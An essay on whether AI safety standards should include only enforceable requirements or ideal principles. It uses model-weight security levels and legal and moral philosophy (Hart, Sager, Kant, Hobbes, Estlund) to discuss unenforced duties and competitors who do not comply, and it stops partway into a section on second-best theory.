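# Whether AI safety standards should follow enforceable law or ideal principles

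## What is an AI safety standard, and in what ways can it be unenforceable?

An AI safety standard is a stated requirement on how people build, test, secure or release AI systems. Companies write such standards for themselves, legislatures pass them as statutes, and governments agree on them at summits. Each must decide how much enforceability should shape its standards. On one view, a standard should include only requirements whose violations some authority can detect and punish. On the opposing view, it should state what safety requires, even if nobody can yet make developers comply.

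The choice matters in practice because no authority enforces most standards for the most capable AI systems. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. It describes most risk management as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions, including California with SB 53, have begun to turn some of these practices into law.

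### Where standards come from

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its safety framework is its published policy on which safeguards a model needs, given its capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the rules on model theft from the framework of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Under those rules, models above a certain capability level needed a set of protections called the ASL-3 Security Standard, and Anthropic committed to evaluating whether those protections would stop most attackers who tried to steal the model.

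Statutes can be much plainer. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool in employment decisions unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year (surveyed in Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). The law addresses discrimination, not catastrophe, but its form is instructive because an employer either has the audit or does not.

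Governments issued the Bletchley Declaration after the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In it, they agreed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", including misuse and cybersecurity risks. No court can enforce the declaration. It is an example of soft law, which consists of codes, principles and declarations that guide conduct without legal force.

### Three questions that get run together

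The example from here on is a requirement that a developer protect the weights of its most capable models from theft by the best-resourced states. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organization RAND, explains why a thief would want them. Producing weights takes data, research and an enormous amount of computing. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the models cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, by RAND's estimate at the time (a token is a bit less than a word). A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of producing them, pays only to run the model, and can use it without restrictions or monitoring.

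What safety requires here depends on what the model can do and what a hostile state would do with it, not on regulators.

What safety requires and what a given body should write into its standard are separate questions, and Anthropic's 2025 text shows how much the answers can differ. Its list of attackers in scope included hacktivists, corporate spies and the company's own employees, but it included state-sponsored programs only where they used broad, untargeted techniques. In the same document, Anthropic said it expected to need a higher standard later, one that would stop state-level thieves. A company can therefore believe, without being dishonest, that safety will soon require more than it is now writing into its rules.

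What can anyone enforce? Here the answer turns on inspectors, courts, budgets and borders.

People often confuse these questions. Whether a measure can be enforced has no bearing on whether safety requires it, because a foreign intelligence service is just as capable when the regulator is short of inspectors. Unenforceability is a real argument for leaving a measure out of the standard, but the argument needs a further premise about what standards are for, and the two sides disagree about that premise.

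### RAND's five security levels

Much of the discussion of weight theft uses a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from the same RAND study. Each level is defined by the strongest class of attacker that a system should withstand.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
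| SL2 | Most professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
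| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

To build the scale, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from password guessing to bribery to military takeover. They asked experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each one was for each class of attacker. They then placed each defense at the lowest level where the attack it protects against became realistic.

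RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to a top state operation. RAND also describes SL5 more cautiously than SL4, saying that a system at SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. The levels are not themselves a standard, and RAND states explicitly that they do not settle how much security any given model needs.

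### Five meanings of "unenforceable"

Somebody who calls SL5 an unenforceable requirement could mean any of five things.

Calling an AI safety standard unenforceable could mean that it has no legal force. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from frontier developers, published a first draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft covers details as specific as the shielding of server racks, but no developer has to follow it. Governments also write texts without legal force. A US order of June 2, 2026 asks developers to let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, under what it calls a "voluntary framework" (R&D World, *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*, 2026).

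What a standard requires can be separated from its legal force, meaning what happens to those who break it. The same list of controls could be used in all four of the ways to govern AI security that RAND has elsewhere sketched: standards that the government enforces, a program that authorizes developers to sell to federal agencies, an industry body that certifies its members, and self-regulation with government help.

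A second complaint is that nobody can detect a breach. This is a serious problem for theft by states. RAND's 2024 study notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts interviewed for it said that the public never hears of the vast majority of top-tier state attacks. A developer could breach the standard "do not let a state steal the weights" for years without it or a regulator knowing.

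A standard can partly avoid this problem by requiring security measures instead of outcomes. An inspector can check whether a network has an outside connection, even if they can't detect a theft that left no trace. But a developer may install everything on the list and still lose the weights, so compliance doesn't guarantee that the rule achieves its aim. RAND's researchers saw the same danger in drafting a very prescriptive framework, which can pull a security team's attention away from its organization's actual needs and toward the checklist.

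Enforcing a standard requires more than detecting violations. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) uses the scholar Bovens's three conditions for accountability: others can observe an actor's conduct, a competent body can make the actor justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost finds that American regulation of medical devices meets all three, since the Food and Drug Administration receives reports of harm and can recall a product or withdraw its authorization.

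The third meaning of "unenforceable" is that no one can impose a sufficient penalty. Suppose a developer saves an amount *C* by skipping a measure, a breach comes to light with probability *p*, and the fine is *F*. If only money matters, the fine deters only if *p* × *F* is larger than *C*. If one breach in ten comes to light, the fine has to be more than ten times the saving. At SL5, the chance of detection is low, for the reasons just given, and the saving is large. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to society and not to the company that pays. A fine also comes after the event and cannot recover stolen weights.

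Fourth, the standard may not cover competitors. An American statute, for example, does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a 2026 policy paper, puts China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier; 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts it about six months behind. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, drew the common conclusion that every month counts when the gap is that small. SL5 would set a laboratory back by months because it means slower work, fewer people with access and awkward limits on training across several sites.

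This complaint applies less well to weight security, though. A developer quickly loses its lead if a rival state steals its weights, so protecting that lead partly makes up for the months spent on security. The same duty would also mean little to many Chinese competitors, since most of them publish their best models for anyone to download. The complaint is stronger against safety measures that slow a developer down without protecting its position.

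### When the measure does not exist yet

People also call a standard unenforceable when what it requires is not technically possible, but "infeasible" is a better word for that problem. A standard is enforceable if someone can detect a breach and an institution can impose a serious penalty for it. A requirement is feasible if the actor can meet it by trying, even if no one can make the actor try.

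A standard that is poorly enforced differs from one that requires technology nobody has developed. A perfect enforcer, with worldwide jurisdiction, a camera in every data center and unlimited fines, would solve the problems of missing legal force, hidden breaches, weak penalties and foreign competitors. But a chip with the necessary protections still wouldn't exist if nobody had designed it. Without an enforcer, absent courts and weak fines wouldn't prevent a willing developer from complying, but the lack of that chip would.

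RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible". The researchers had left out any measure that needed novel research, so the obstacle was engineering that had yet to be done, and they did not suggest that SL5 was permanently out of reach. They also thought that developers would probably need help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, the study's first author, later proposed a national program in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* to give the country the option of SL5 if it became strategically important.

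The position has partly changed since 2024. In August 2026, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presented a design for SL5 facilities that run trained models, and said that operators can build them today with proven technologies. The conditions are strict: limited connections to the outside, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but its claim is still about a design, and it advises interested parties to begin detailed design and prototyping.

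Training new models and doing research on them at SL5 looks considerably further off. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have that option by 2028 or 2029, with protection against an attacker that has about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The gaps they list include memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which depends on a separate processor, and commercial threat models, which leave out physical attacks. Nobody knows how to reliably screen training data for content planted by a skilled adversary. The draft's limits on data leaving the secure enclaves may also make training across several sites infeasible.

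Whether a standard is feasible also depends on who is trying to meet it. The draft describes its system for vetting staff as the best a private company can do to approximate a government security clearance, and leaves open whether that is good enough. *AI Security Priorities* goes further and says that only government can supply some of what SL5 needs, such as counterintelligence support against foreign infiltration. If so, a company cannot meet SL5 alone, but may be able to by working with a state.

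Whether a requirement is feasible also depends on its wording. In 2024, no one could have met the requirement "Protect these weights at SL5", but everyone could have met "Do not create weights that need SL5 until you can protect them" by not building them. Complying would have been expensive and unpopular, but still feasible.

### The two positions

People who want standards to follow enforceable law argue first that a company should be able to tell whether it complies, as an employer in New York can by checking the date on an audit. RAND's researchers observed that without shared reference points, organizations "can reach wildly different conceptions" of what good security is. Outsiders also find a rule with a penalty more believable than a promise without one. The strongest motive is probably equal treatment. An enforced rule applies to every company, whereas an unenforced ideal costs money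 only to the scrupulous ones, which gives their rivals an advantage.

People who want standards to follow principle fear that enforceable standards will drift toward what companies already do, because what an authority can readily check and punish tends to be close to current practice. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the security of frontier developers at roughly Security Level 3 (SL3). This is one commentator's rough estimate, but it is consistent with RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which breaks the level down into 262 controls that an organization can put in place within six to 12 months. A drafter who required only what was practical to enforce would end up near SL3. The standard would then omit theft by states without anyone having judged the danger to be small.

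That omission would affect how data centers are built. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centers now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers, and the SL5 Task Force chose to begin with buildings and hardware because nobody can retrofit them at short notice. A requirement can guide an architect years before an inspector could enforce it. Some drafters try to build this resistance to drift into the wording itself. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as METR (2025) quotes it, commits its signatories to a framework that is at the forefront of the field and "goes beyond best practice".

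The two camps can agree that certain models need SL5 and that no regulator could police it this year, yet still disagree about whether the statute should include SL5 or stop at SL3.

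## Does a requirement still bind when nobody can enforce it?

Suppose a statute requires developers to meet SL5, but the regulator cannot check whether they do. One developer stops at SL3, knowing that nobody will find out. Most people would say the developer has broken the law. Some legal philosophers would have disagreed, because they thought that having a duty just means facing the prospect of punishment. If they were right, this developer would have no duty to reach SL5, and putting SL5 in the statute would have added nothing.

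### Threats and obligations

In 1832, the English jurist John Austin held that laws are commands from a sovereign. He defined a command as a wish backed by a threat, and a duty as liability to the threatened harm. The best-known reply is *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, the fifth chapter of Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961).

Hart imagines a gunman who tells a man to hand over his money or be shot. If the man pays, we would say that he was obliged to pay, but not that he had an obligation to pay. Saying that he was obliged is mostly a statement about his beliefs and motives, namely that he expected serious harm and paid to avoid it. Whether he had an obligation doesn't depend on his beliefs or motives. Someone called up for military service has an obligation to report even if he is sure that nobody will ever catch him, and whether or not he turns up.

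Austin could answer part of this, because he defined duty by the actual chance of punishment, not the person's fear of it. Many later theorists liked the definition because it replaced an elusive idea with one that sounded scientific. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the view its most famous form in 1897, when he described law as a prophecy of what courts will do. A company's lawyers reason similarly when they estimate what a breach would cost. But if duty were only the chance of punishment, a developer could get rid of its duty to protect its model weights by hiding its breaches well enough.

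Hart makes two objections to this predictive view. First, breaking a rule gives officials a justification for punishment as well as giving observers a reason to expect it. A judge who fines a developer can't justify the fine by pointing out that a fine was likely. Second, if "he had an obligation" meant "he was likely to suffer for disobeying", it would be a contradiction to say that a man had an obligation to report for service but had bribed the police and was in no danger. But people often say such things and are understood.

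Most legal philosophers came to side with Hart. *Law Is the Command of the Sovereign*, an article that reconsiders his argument, calls the dominance of his view "hegemonic". Frederick Schauer objected in *The Force of Law* (2015) that legal philosophers had neglected coercion and overestimated how often people obey the law for its own sake. His argument is a good reason to expect poor compliance with an unenforceable standard, but it doesn't reduce what the standard requires.

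Hart's argument defends duties against individual failures of enforcement within a working legal system, and this limit matters more for AI. He conceded that unless the system generally punishes offenders, there may be "little or no point" in making statements about a particular person's obligations. He compared such statements to the call "he is out" in cricket, which assumes that the players and umpire will do what they usually do. The developer that secretly stops at SL3 fits his argument if the regulator enforces the rest of the statute, but a voluntary standard with no regulator behind it fits less easily.

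Hart thought an obligation could exist without courts or fines. He held that a group's rule imposes an obligation when members insist on it and put serious pressure on anyone who breaks it, though that pressure may be only criticism and shame. Etiquette doesn't meet this standard, so although a man ought to take his hat off indoors, it would be odd to say he has an obligation to.

Whether frontier developers have an obligation in this sense to protect their weights depends on how the people around them react to neglect. They probably have an obligation to take basic precautions, since a company that left its weights on an open server would be widely condemned. It is much harder to argue that they have an obligation to meet the draft SL5 standard.

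All of this concerns rules that a group already accepts. In later work, Hart distinguished the morality a society accepts from the principles people use to criticize it. An industry could consider SL3 adequate and still be mistaken.

### Norms that courts only partly enforce

American constitutional law has long included duties that courts decline to enforce in full. Sager gave the classic account of them in *Fair Measure* (1978), and Fallon, in *Judicially Manageable Standards and Constitutional Meaning* (2006), calls him the pathbreaker on the subject.

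Sager observed that the tests courts use often prohibit less than the Constitution does. In many cases, judges chose these tests because they doubted that federal courts could devise and enforce workable standards for state governments, for example when applying the guarantee of equal protection to state taxes and regulations. They had not concluded that the constitutional norm itself was narrow. A judge's doubts about what a court can do are not evidence of what the Constitution means, so the norm remains valid to its "full conceptual limits", and the court's test shows only how far judges will go in enforcing it. Officials must still obey the part of the norm that courts don't enforce. As Fallon quotes Sager, their legal obligations there "are to be understood to remain in full force".

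Fallon's clearest example is prison discipline. When an inmate complains of unfair discipline, federal courts ask only whether "some evidence" supports the prison's decision. If officials punish an inmate out of spite, knowing he is innocent, the court will let the punishment stand as long as they can point to a scrap of evidence against him. The officials have still taken away his liberty without due process of law, which the Constitution forbids. The test was meant to guide judges on when to intervene, not officials on how to decide. Courts have practical reasons to use it, since they can easily see whether a file contains evidence but not whether the official judged it correctly, and they may expect many prisoners' suits to be trivial.

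Sometimes courts do not enforce a requirement at all. In *Vieth v. Jubelirer* (2004), four Supreme Court justices assumed that drawing electoral districts with too much regard for party advantage is unlawful, but they refused to hear such claims because they could find no manageable test for "too much". In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), a majority closed the federal courts to these claims. The legislators who draw the maps must still obey the Constitution. Tushnet (1992), in *The Constitution Outside the Courts*, notes that state and federal legislators and executive officials must swear an oath to support the Constitution, and that scholars had paid little systematic attention to what the oath commits them to.

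The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical statute that requires developers to protect the weights of their most capable models from theft by the best-resourced states. Inspectors check for outside network connections and review staff vetting records. One developer passes every check but has good reason to think that a contractor with access to the weights works for a foreign intelligence service. If it does nothing, it breaks the law even though it has satisfied the inspectors, which puts it in the same position as the spiteful prison officials.

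Daryl Levinson, a constitutional scholar, rejects the distinction this reasoning depends on. He thinks courts shape rights and remedies together, and that a right with no remedy is no right. He says that anyone who speaks of a pure constitutional meaning behind the tests is imagining a "Platonic ideal". A skeptic about AI standards could similarly argue that the statute really requires only what the inspectors check.

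Fallon agrees with Levinson that practical judgment runs all through constitutional law, and he admits that it is often hard to say where a court stops interpreting and starts designing a test. He still thinks Levinson goes too far. The justices in *Vieth* would have been talking nonsense if a practice could not be unlawful without a court to stop it. Many constitutional provisions are also addressed in the first place to people other than judges. (The First Amendment opens with the words "Congress shall make no law".)

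His best reply is that lawyers compare tests by how often each one misses real violations and how often it flags innocent conduct, which makes sense only if a violation is something other than a failed test. Anyone who designs data center inspections has to make the same comparison, but if the statute required only what inspectors check, no inspection could ever miss a violation.

Courts also sometimes enforce more than a norm requires. In 1975, Henry Monaghan doubted that the Constitution itself demands the *Miranda* warnings that American police give suspects, but he defended them as a clear rule protecting something that courts would otherwise struggle to protect. A ban on all outside connections to a data center could work the same way. Some connections might be harmless, but an inspector can find a cable more easily than judge what passes through it. The limits of enforcement can therefore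 make a test looser or stricter than the norm without changing the norm itself.

### Who owes the duty?

Besides punishing people, institutions assign duties and settle what those duties require. Some philosophers think that without institutions, people would not owe one another justice. If any of this is true, the content of a standard might depend on institutions.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996) that some rights cannot exist until an institution gives someone the matching duty. A right not to be assaulted can exist without such an institution, because everyone has the duty to refrain and the victim knows who violated the right. But a right to food requires someone to provide the food, and until an institution gives a particular person or agency that job, a hungry person has no one to make the claim against. O'Neill concluded that declaring such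 a right without creating the institution means very little.

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, replied in "Elements of a Theory of Human Rights" (2004) that people often assert a right in order to argue for the institution that would secure it, so the right has to come first. He also argued that a duty can exist before anyone has assigned it. His example was the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which neighbors reportedly heard without helping (later accounts cast doubt on parts of the story). No rule specified which neighbor should act, but Sen thought each had a duty to seriously consider what they could reasonably do.

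Neither philosopher makes the content of a duty depend on punishment. O'Neill requires an identifiable person who owes the duty, and someone can owe a duty that nobody enforces. Her argument is also about rights, which she regards as less fundamental than obligations. She accepts that people can have obligations to which no one holds a corresponding right.

Weight security mostly passes her test. One company trained the model, stores the weights and decides who can access them, so that company clearly has to protect them even if no regulator exists. The exceptions are protections that only a government can supply, such as counterintelligence support. A developer that doesn't get the help it needs can't say who failed to provide it unless a law gives the job to a particular agency.

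The problem is worse for an ideal principle such as keeping the risk of catastrophe very low. If ten developers each add a little to the risk, the principle doesn't specify how much each developer has to cut. Sen is probably right that they all owe something before anyone divides up the work. But O'Neill's advice to name who must do what is more useful to a drafter.

### When people disagree about what is safe

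In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant argued that life without public law would be unjust even if everyone meant well. Two honest neighbors might disagree about the boundary between their fields. Each would act on their own judgment, with no standing to impose it on the other. Kant held that property claims are only provisional until a public authority can settle such disputes, and that people therefore have a duty to submit to one.

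Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people who share a society often need a common course of action but still disagree about justice after every argument has been made. The law gives them one rule to act on, even though many of them think it's the wrong one. Someone who follows a private theory of justice instead of the statute brings back the problem the statute was supposed to solve.

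This argument has force for AI because honest people disagree about whether developers should guard model weights at all. Some companies publish theirs for anyone to download. They say that openness helps researchers and keeps a few firms from controlling the technology. They think a duty to guard weights demands the wrong thing, so better inspections would not answer their objection. If one developer guards its weights while another publishes an equally capable model, the first has protected the world from very little. The two need a common rule, and neither can establish one through its own reasoning.

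However, a common rule requires an authority to choose it, and that authority need not have the power to punish. Two companies could accept an arbitrator's ruling on which models need SL5 even if the arbitrator could not fine anyone. Kant did also want the state to coerce people, partly because he worried, as Thomas Hobbes did, that they could not otherwise count on each other to comply. That worry arises even when everyone agrees on what the rule says.

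Kant himself also holds that people who have no state have a duty to form one. No institution could have created that duty, and no one could have it if duties arose only with enforcement. This suggests that, even before any body exists to decide which AI models need protection, governments and developers could be obliged to help set one up.

The neighbors' dispute also differs from weight security because one neighbor can gain land only if the other loses it. A developer that goes beyond a statute's SL3 requirement takes nothing from its rivals, although it may fall behind them. Waldron's argument gives developers a reason to obey a law they consider too strict, but no reason to do only what the law requires when they consider it too lax.

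### Duties across borders

In "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005), Thomas Nagel argued that the demand for social and economic equality applies only among people who live under the same sovereign. He reasoned that a state owes its citizens a justification for the inequalities its laws produce because it both forces them to obey those laws and claims to act in their name. No government has that relationship with the whole world, so Nagel thought the demand does not apply across borders.

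Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel answered Nagel the following year in "Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?" (Latin for "No justice outside the state?"). They objected that he had left only two possibilities, full equality among citizens and bare humanitarian concern for everyone else. Much of international life falls in between. The World Trade Organization, for instance, makes rules that most countries can't realistically refuse. Cohen and Sabel argued that people living under such rules can demand that the rule-makers consider their interests and give reasons for decisions, even without a world state.

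Nagel's view probably does not excuse a developer from a duty to protect people abroad from a stolen model, even though they share no government with the developer. His restriction covers economic equality. He accepted that some duties hold between any two people, including duties not to use violence against others and to relieve extreme threats to them when this does not require too serious a sacrifice. If thieves could use a model to help make a pathogen, keeping it away from them looks much more like one of these basic duties than like sharing wealth fairly.

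The condition about excessive burden could still excuse the developer, since SL5 would set it back by months. That depends on whether losing the weights counts as endangering people or as failing to rescue them. The developer can say that the thief does the harm, but it built the dangerous model and chose to keep it where a thief could get it. It is more like a laboratory that stores a lethal virus behind a weak lock than a passer-by who sees someone drowning. People accept much larger burdens to avoid endangering others than to rescue them, so the duty probably still applies even if Nagel is right about equality.

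Cohen and Sabel's view makes a difference to who gets a say. Suppose an international body with real power over every country sets the security levels for frontier models. On their view, people in a country with no frontier developer could demand a hearing from that body as a matter of justice, a claim Nagel would deny them.

### Principles that nobody has adopted

Sager's argument applies to AI most easily when a legislature has already enacted the requirement. A shortage of inspectors is then like a judge's lack of expertise, because both limit enforcement without changing what the law requires. Enforcement can also improve without a change to the statute, since a court that can't evaluate a data center's design might leave the job to an agency that can.

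A company's own safety framework is a weaker case because the company can usually rewrite it whenever it likes, while the officials Sager had in mind can't rewrite the Constitution. But the company chose and published the commitment, so it can't claim to have promised less merely because nobody checks.

Sager's argument doesn't help with a principle that nobody has adopted. He starts from a constitutional text that everyone involved accepts as law, and asks how much of it still binds when courts hold back from enforcing it. The draft SL5 standard has no legal force, so anyone who says that developers already have a duty to meet it needs a moral argument, based on the danger of theft and what developers owe the people it would endanger. That argument may well be sound, but a developer can dispute it, while a prison official can't dispute that due process is the law.

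Sager's reasoning covers cases where courts hold back because of their own limits and officials could comply if they tried. It doesn't show that a requirement binds when compliance is infeasible, as when a developer would need a chip nobody has designed. The philosopher David Estlund has studied infeasible requirements in detail.

The law also treats private companies differently from officials. An official uses public power and has sworn to use it lawfully. A company is entitled to fair warning of what it can be punished for, and American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague to provide it. If a statute demanded protection against the most capable states and left the details open, a developer could reasonably fear being punished for missing a measure nobody had mentioned. The legislature can address this concern by limiting penalties to duties it has spelled out, and still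 keep the broader aim in the statute.

Fallon sees the American Constitution in roughly this way, as partly aspirational, with ideals that remain constitutional even if courts leave them unfulfilled for a time. A legislature could likewise enact SL5 as the goal while inspectors enforced only SL3, and developers would then have a legal duty that went beyond the inspections. But legislators deciding whether to enact SL5 would face the objection that unenforced rules burden only the scrupulous. Sager never had to answer that objection because the Constitution was already in force.

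## Does one developer's duty change when its competitors will not comply?

Unlike the prison officials in Sager's argument, a frontier developer has competitors, and its complaint about an unenforced standard is usually about them. It says it would meet SL5 if the others did, but it won't accept months of delay while they stay at SL3. It may believe that its duty lapses once others fail to comply, or it may accept the duty but fear that going first would do harm because less careful companies would take over the field.

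### Hobbes on going first

The classic case for waiting until others comply comes from Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes lists rules he calls laws of nature, such as keeping agreements, treating others as equals and seeking peace. In chapter 15 he says these laws always bind *in foro interno* (Latin for "in the inner court"), meaning that everyone must always want people to follow them. They bind *in foro externo*, in outward action, only where a person has enough security that others will follow them too. Someone who kept every promise where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and bring about his own ruin. Hobbes did not think the laws could demand this, because he thought their purpose was to preserve life.

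Chapter 14 applies the same idea to agreements. If two people promise to do something for each other and no power can compel them both, whoever performs first "does but betray himself to his enemy". Once a government can compel the other party, the fear that they won't perform is no longer reasonable, and the person who agreed to go first must do so.

On Hobbes's view, a developer still has a duty when its competitors will not comply. The inner duty requires a real and constant effort, and his first law of nature requires everyone to seek peace as far as they have any hope of getting it. A developer that takes his view would have to work for conditions in which all developers could safely comply, for instance by supporting a common rule and inspectors to check compliance. If it has good assurance that the others will comply but does not comply itself, Hobbes would say it is seeking war.

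He also holds that a fear cancels an agreement only if its cause arose after the agreement was made, because something that did not stop a man from making a promise should not stop him from keeping it. A developer that knew it had rivals when it promised to pause could not later cite their existence as an excuse for not pausing.

Commercial disadvantage is also much less serious than the harms Hobbes had in mind, which were death and the loss of the means to live. A developer that spends months on security may lose customers and, at worst, go out of business.

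The bigger difference is who gets hurt. When two of Hobbes's neighbors refuse to disarm, each threatens someone who is also refusing. A stolen AI model could harm millions of people who do not run AI companies and have not refused to follow any safety standard. One developer's bad conduct does not seem to release another from its duty to protect those people.

### Unwilling and unable

A developer could also argue, without appealing to self-preservation, that a safe industry is impossible because companies will never behave that way. Most philosophers accept some version of "ought implies can", the principle that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, grants the principle for the sake of argument but denies that it supports this kind of claim, because people often fail to do things they could easily do.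 Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, gives the example that he will not dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could.

Estlund defines a person as able to do something exactly when she would usually succeed if she tried and kept trying. He tests this definition on Bill, who dumps his household garbage by the roadside. Bill has no phobia or illness, but he is so selfish that he can't bring himself to take the garbage to the curb. Nobody would accept this as a reason why Bill may dump it. Estlund then imagines Nina making the same plea, then Kim, and eventually the whole human race. The plea fails for each of them as it did for Bill, no matter how many people make it.

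By this definition, a developer can pause training, because training would stop if its managers told the staff to stop and stuck to the decision. A company that says "We can't, in this market" usually means that it doesn't want to bear the cost, and the argument is no stronger when nine other companies make it too.

Estlund leaves room for two other defenses. One is that a duty demands an unreasonable sacrifice. A developer making this defense would have to argue from the value of what it would give up, not from how few companies would give it up. The other is that a failure to do the right thing can be excused. Someone who is too frightened to cross a high glass bridge to save a life may deserve little blame, even though crossing was the right thing to do. But the excuse fails if the same person would cross to save a cat. A developer that delays a launch by three months to polish the product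 likewise can't use competition as an excuse when safety requires the same delay.

Some philosophers think Estlund is too strict. David Wiens argues in *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* that a person's motivational failings can limit what justice demands of her, at least if she makes a good-faith effort to overcome them. He concludes more broadly that justice demands only what people are sufficiently likely to be motivated to do. Estlund defended his position in *Reply to Wiens* (2015). Nicholas Southwood thinks Estlund's original objection fails, but in a way that gives Estlund the basis for another. If Wiens's broad conclusion is right, an industry's reluctance could reduce what justice demands of it. His narrower claim would help only a developer that had seriously tried to comply.

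The principle that "ought implies can" releases a developer from the duty to bring the whole industry's risk down to a safe level if a rival keeps going, because one company cannot do that alone. The companies could do it together, so the duty seems to fall on them jointly, but it isn't obvious what that requires of each.

Estlund gives an example of this problem. A patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Surgery without stitching would make the death agonizing. Each doctor will go golfing whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, because nobody will stitch the wound, and Patch has no wound to stitch. The patient seems to have been wronged, yet neither doctor on his own ought to have acted differently.

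Estlund answers with what he calls a plural requirement. In his example of two doctors, Slice must cut if Patch stitches, and Patch must stitch if Slice cuts. He adds that both ought to do their part, although this joint requirement is not an obligation of either doctor individually. He admits that a requirement that falls on nobody is puzzling.

The example works because both doctors have already made up their minds. In real life, Slice could phone Patch, or the hospital could order them both back. Developers can also negotiate, and a government can give orders to all the companies in its territory. A developer that only waits for the others therefore usually has not done everything it could.

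### What to do when someone will fall short

Philosophers have a standard case for asking what people should do when they can predict a failure. Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) devised it in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter took it up in "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" (1986). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and reviews it, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never reviews it, the student will get no offer. The professor is able to do the review, but if she agrees to do it, she will not.

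Actualists say she should decline. In a passage reproduced in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter judge options by "what agents would do were they to adopt them", and she would do nothing after agreeing. Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Both answers are uncomfortable. If she follows the possibilist's advice only as far as agreeing, the student is left without a job. The actualist's advice excuses her from a duty because she is lazy, when a more reliable colleague would have had to agree.

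Jackson and Pargetter hold that she ought to agree to the review and do it, but also that she ought not to agree. They avoid contradiction by denying that a duty to do two things together implies a duty to do each separately. Estlund takes no side on whether she should agree, but he accepts this logical point and builds on it.

He distinguishes what someone is required to do outright from what they are required to do given that someone will fall short, which he calls a concessive requirement. The professor is required outright to agree to the review and do it. If she is also required to decline, that is only because she will break the outright requirement. The outright requirement applies whether or not she will meet it.

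Suppose two developers, A and B, both ought to pause, but B refuses. Perhaps A then ought to keep going. That would be a concessive requirement, one that depends on B's refusal, and it wouldn't show that both developers were free to continue from the start.

Unlike the professor, who is predicting her own failure, A is predicting B's. Possibilists tell people to disregard their own future failings, since they could do better. They have no reason to tell A to disregard B's, because B's choice isn't among A's options. Actualists and possibilists therefore both let A treat B's refusal as a fact. They disagree only about A's predictions of its own behavior. Suppose A says that pausing would end its safety research, although it could keep employing those researchers during the pause. If A would dismiss them to save money, an actualist counts the lost research against pausing, and a possibilist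 does not.

Estlund defends ideal principles against the charge that they are false, but his argument doesn't show that a legislature should enact them. His example is an economy imagined by the political theorist Joseph Carens, in which taxes make everyone's income equal and people still work to earn as much as they can before tax. Estlund agrees that nobody should set up this system if people wouldn't work that hard, and he calls institutional proposals that ignore how people will behave "worthless". He defends only the combined claim that society ought to set up the system and comply with it. A drafter who wants SL5 in a statute therefore needs a separate argument about what the clause would do there.

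### Two developers and one pause

Whether a competitor's refusal to comply changes what a developer should do depends on whether the developer's own compliance still helps. Economists call this the problem of second best, after Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956). An economy has to meet several conditions to be fully efficient. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents one condition from being met, meeting all the others may leave people worse off than departing from some of those as well.

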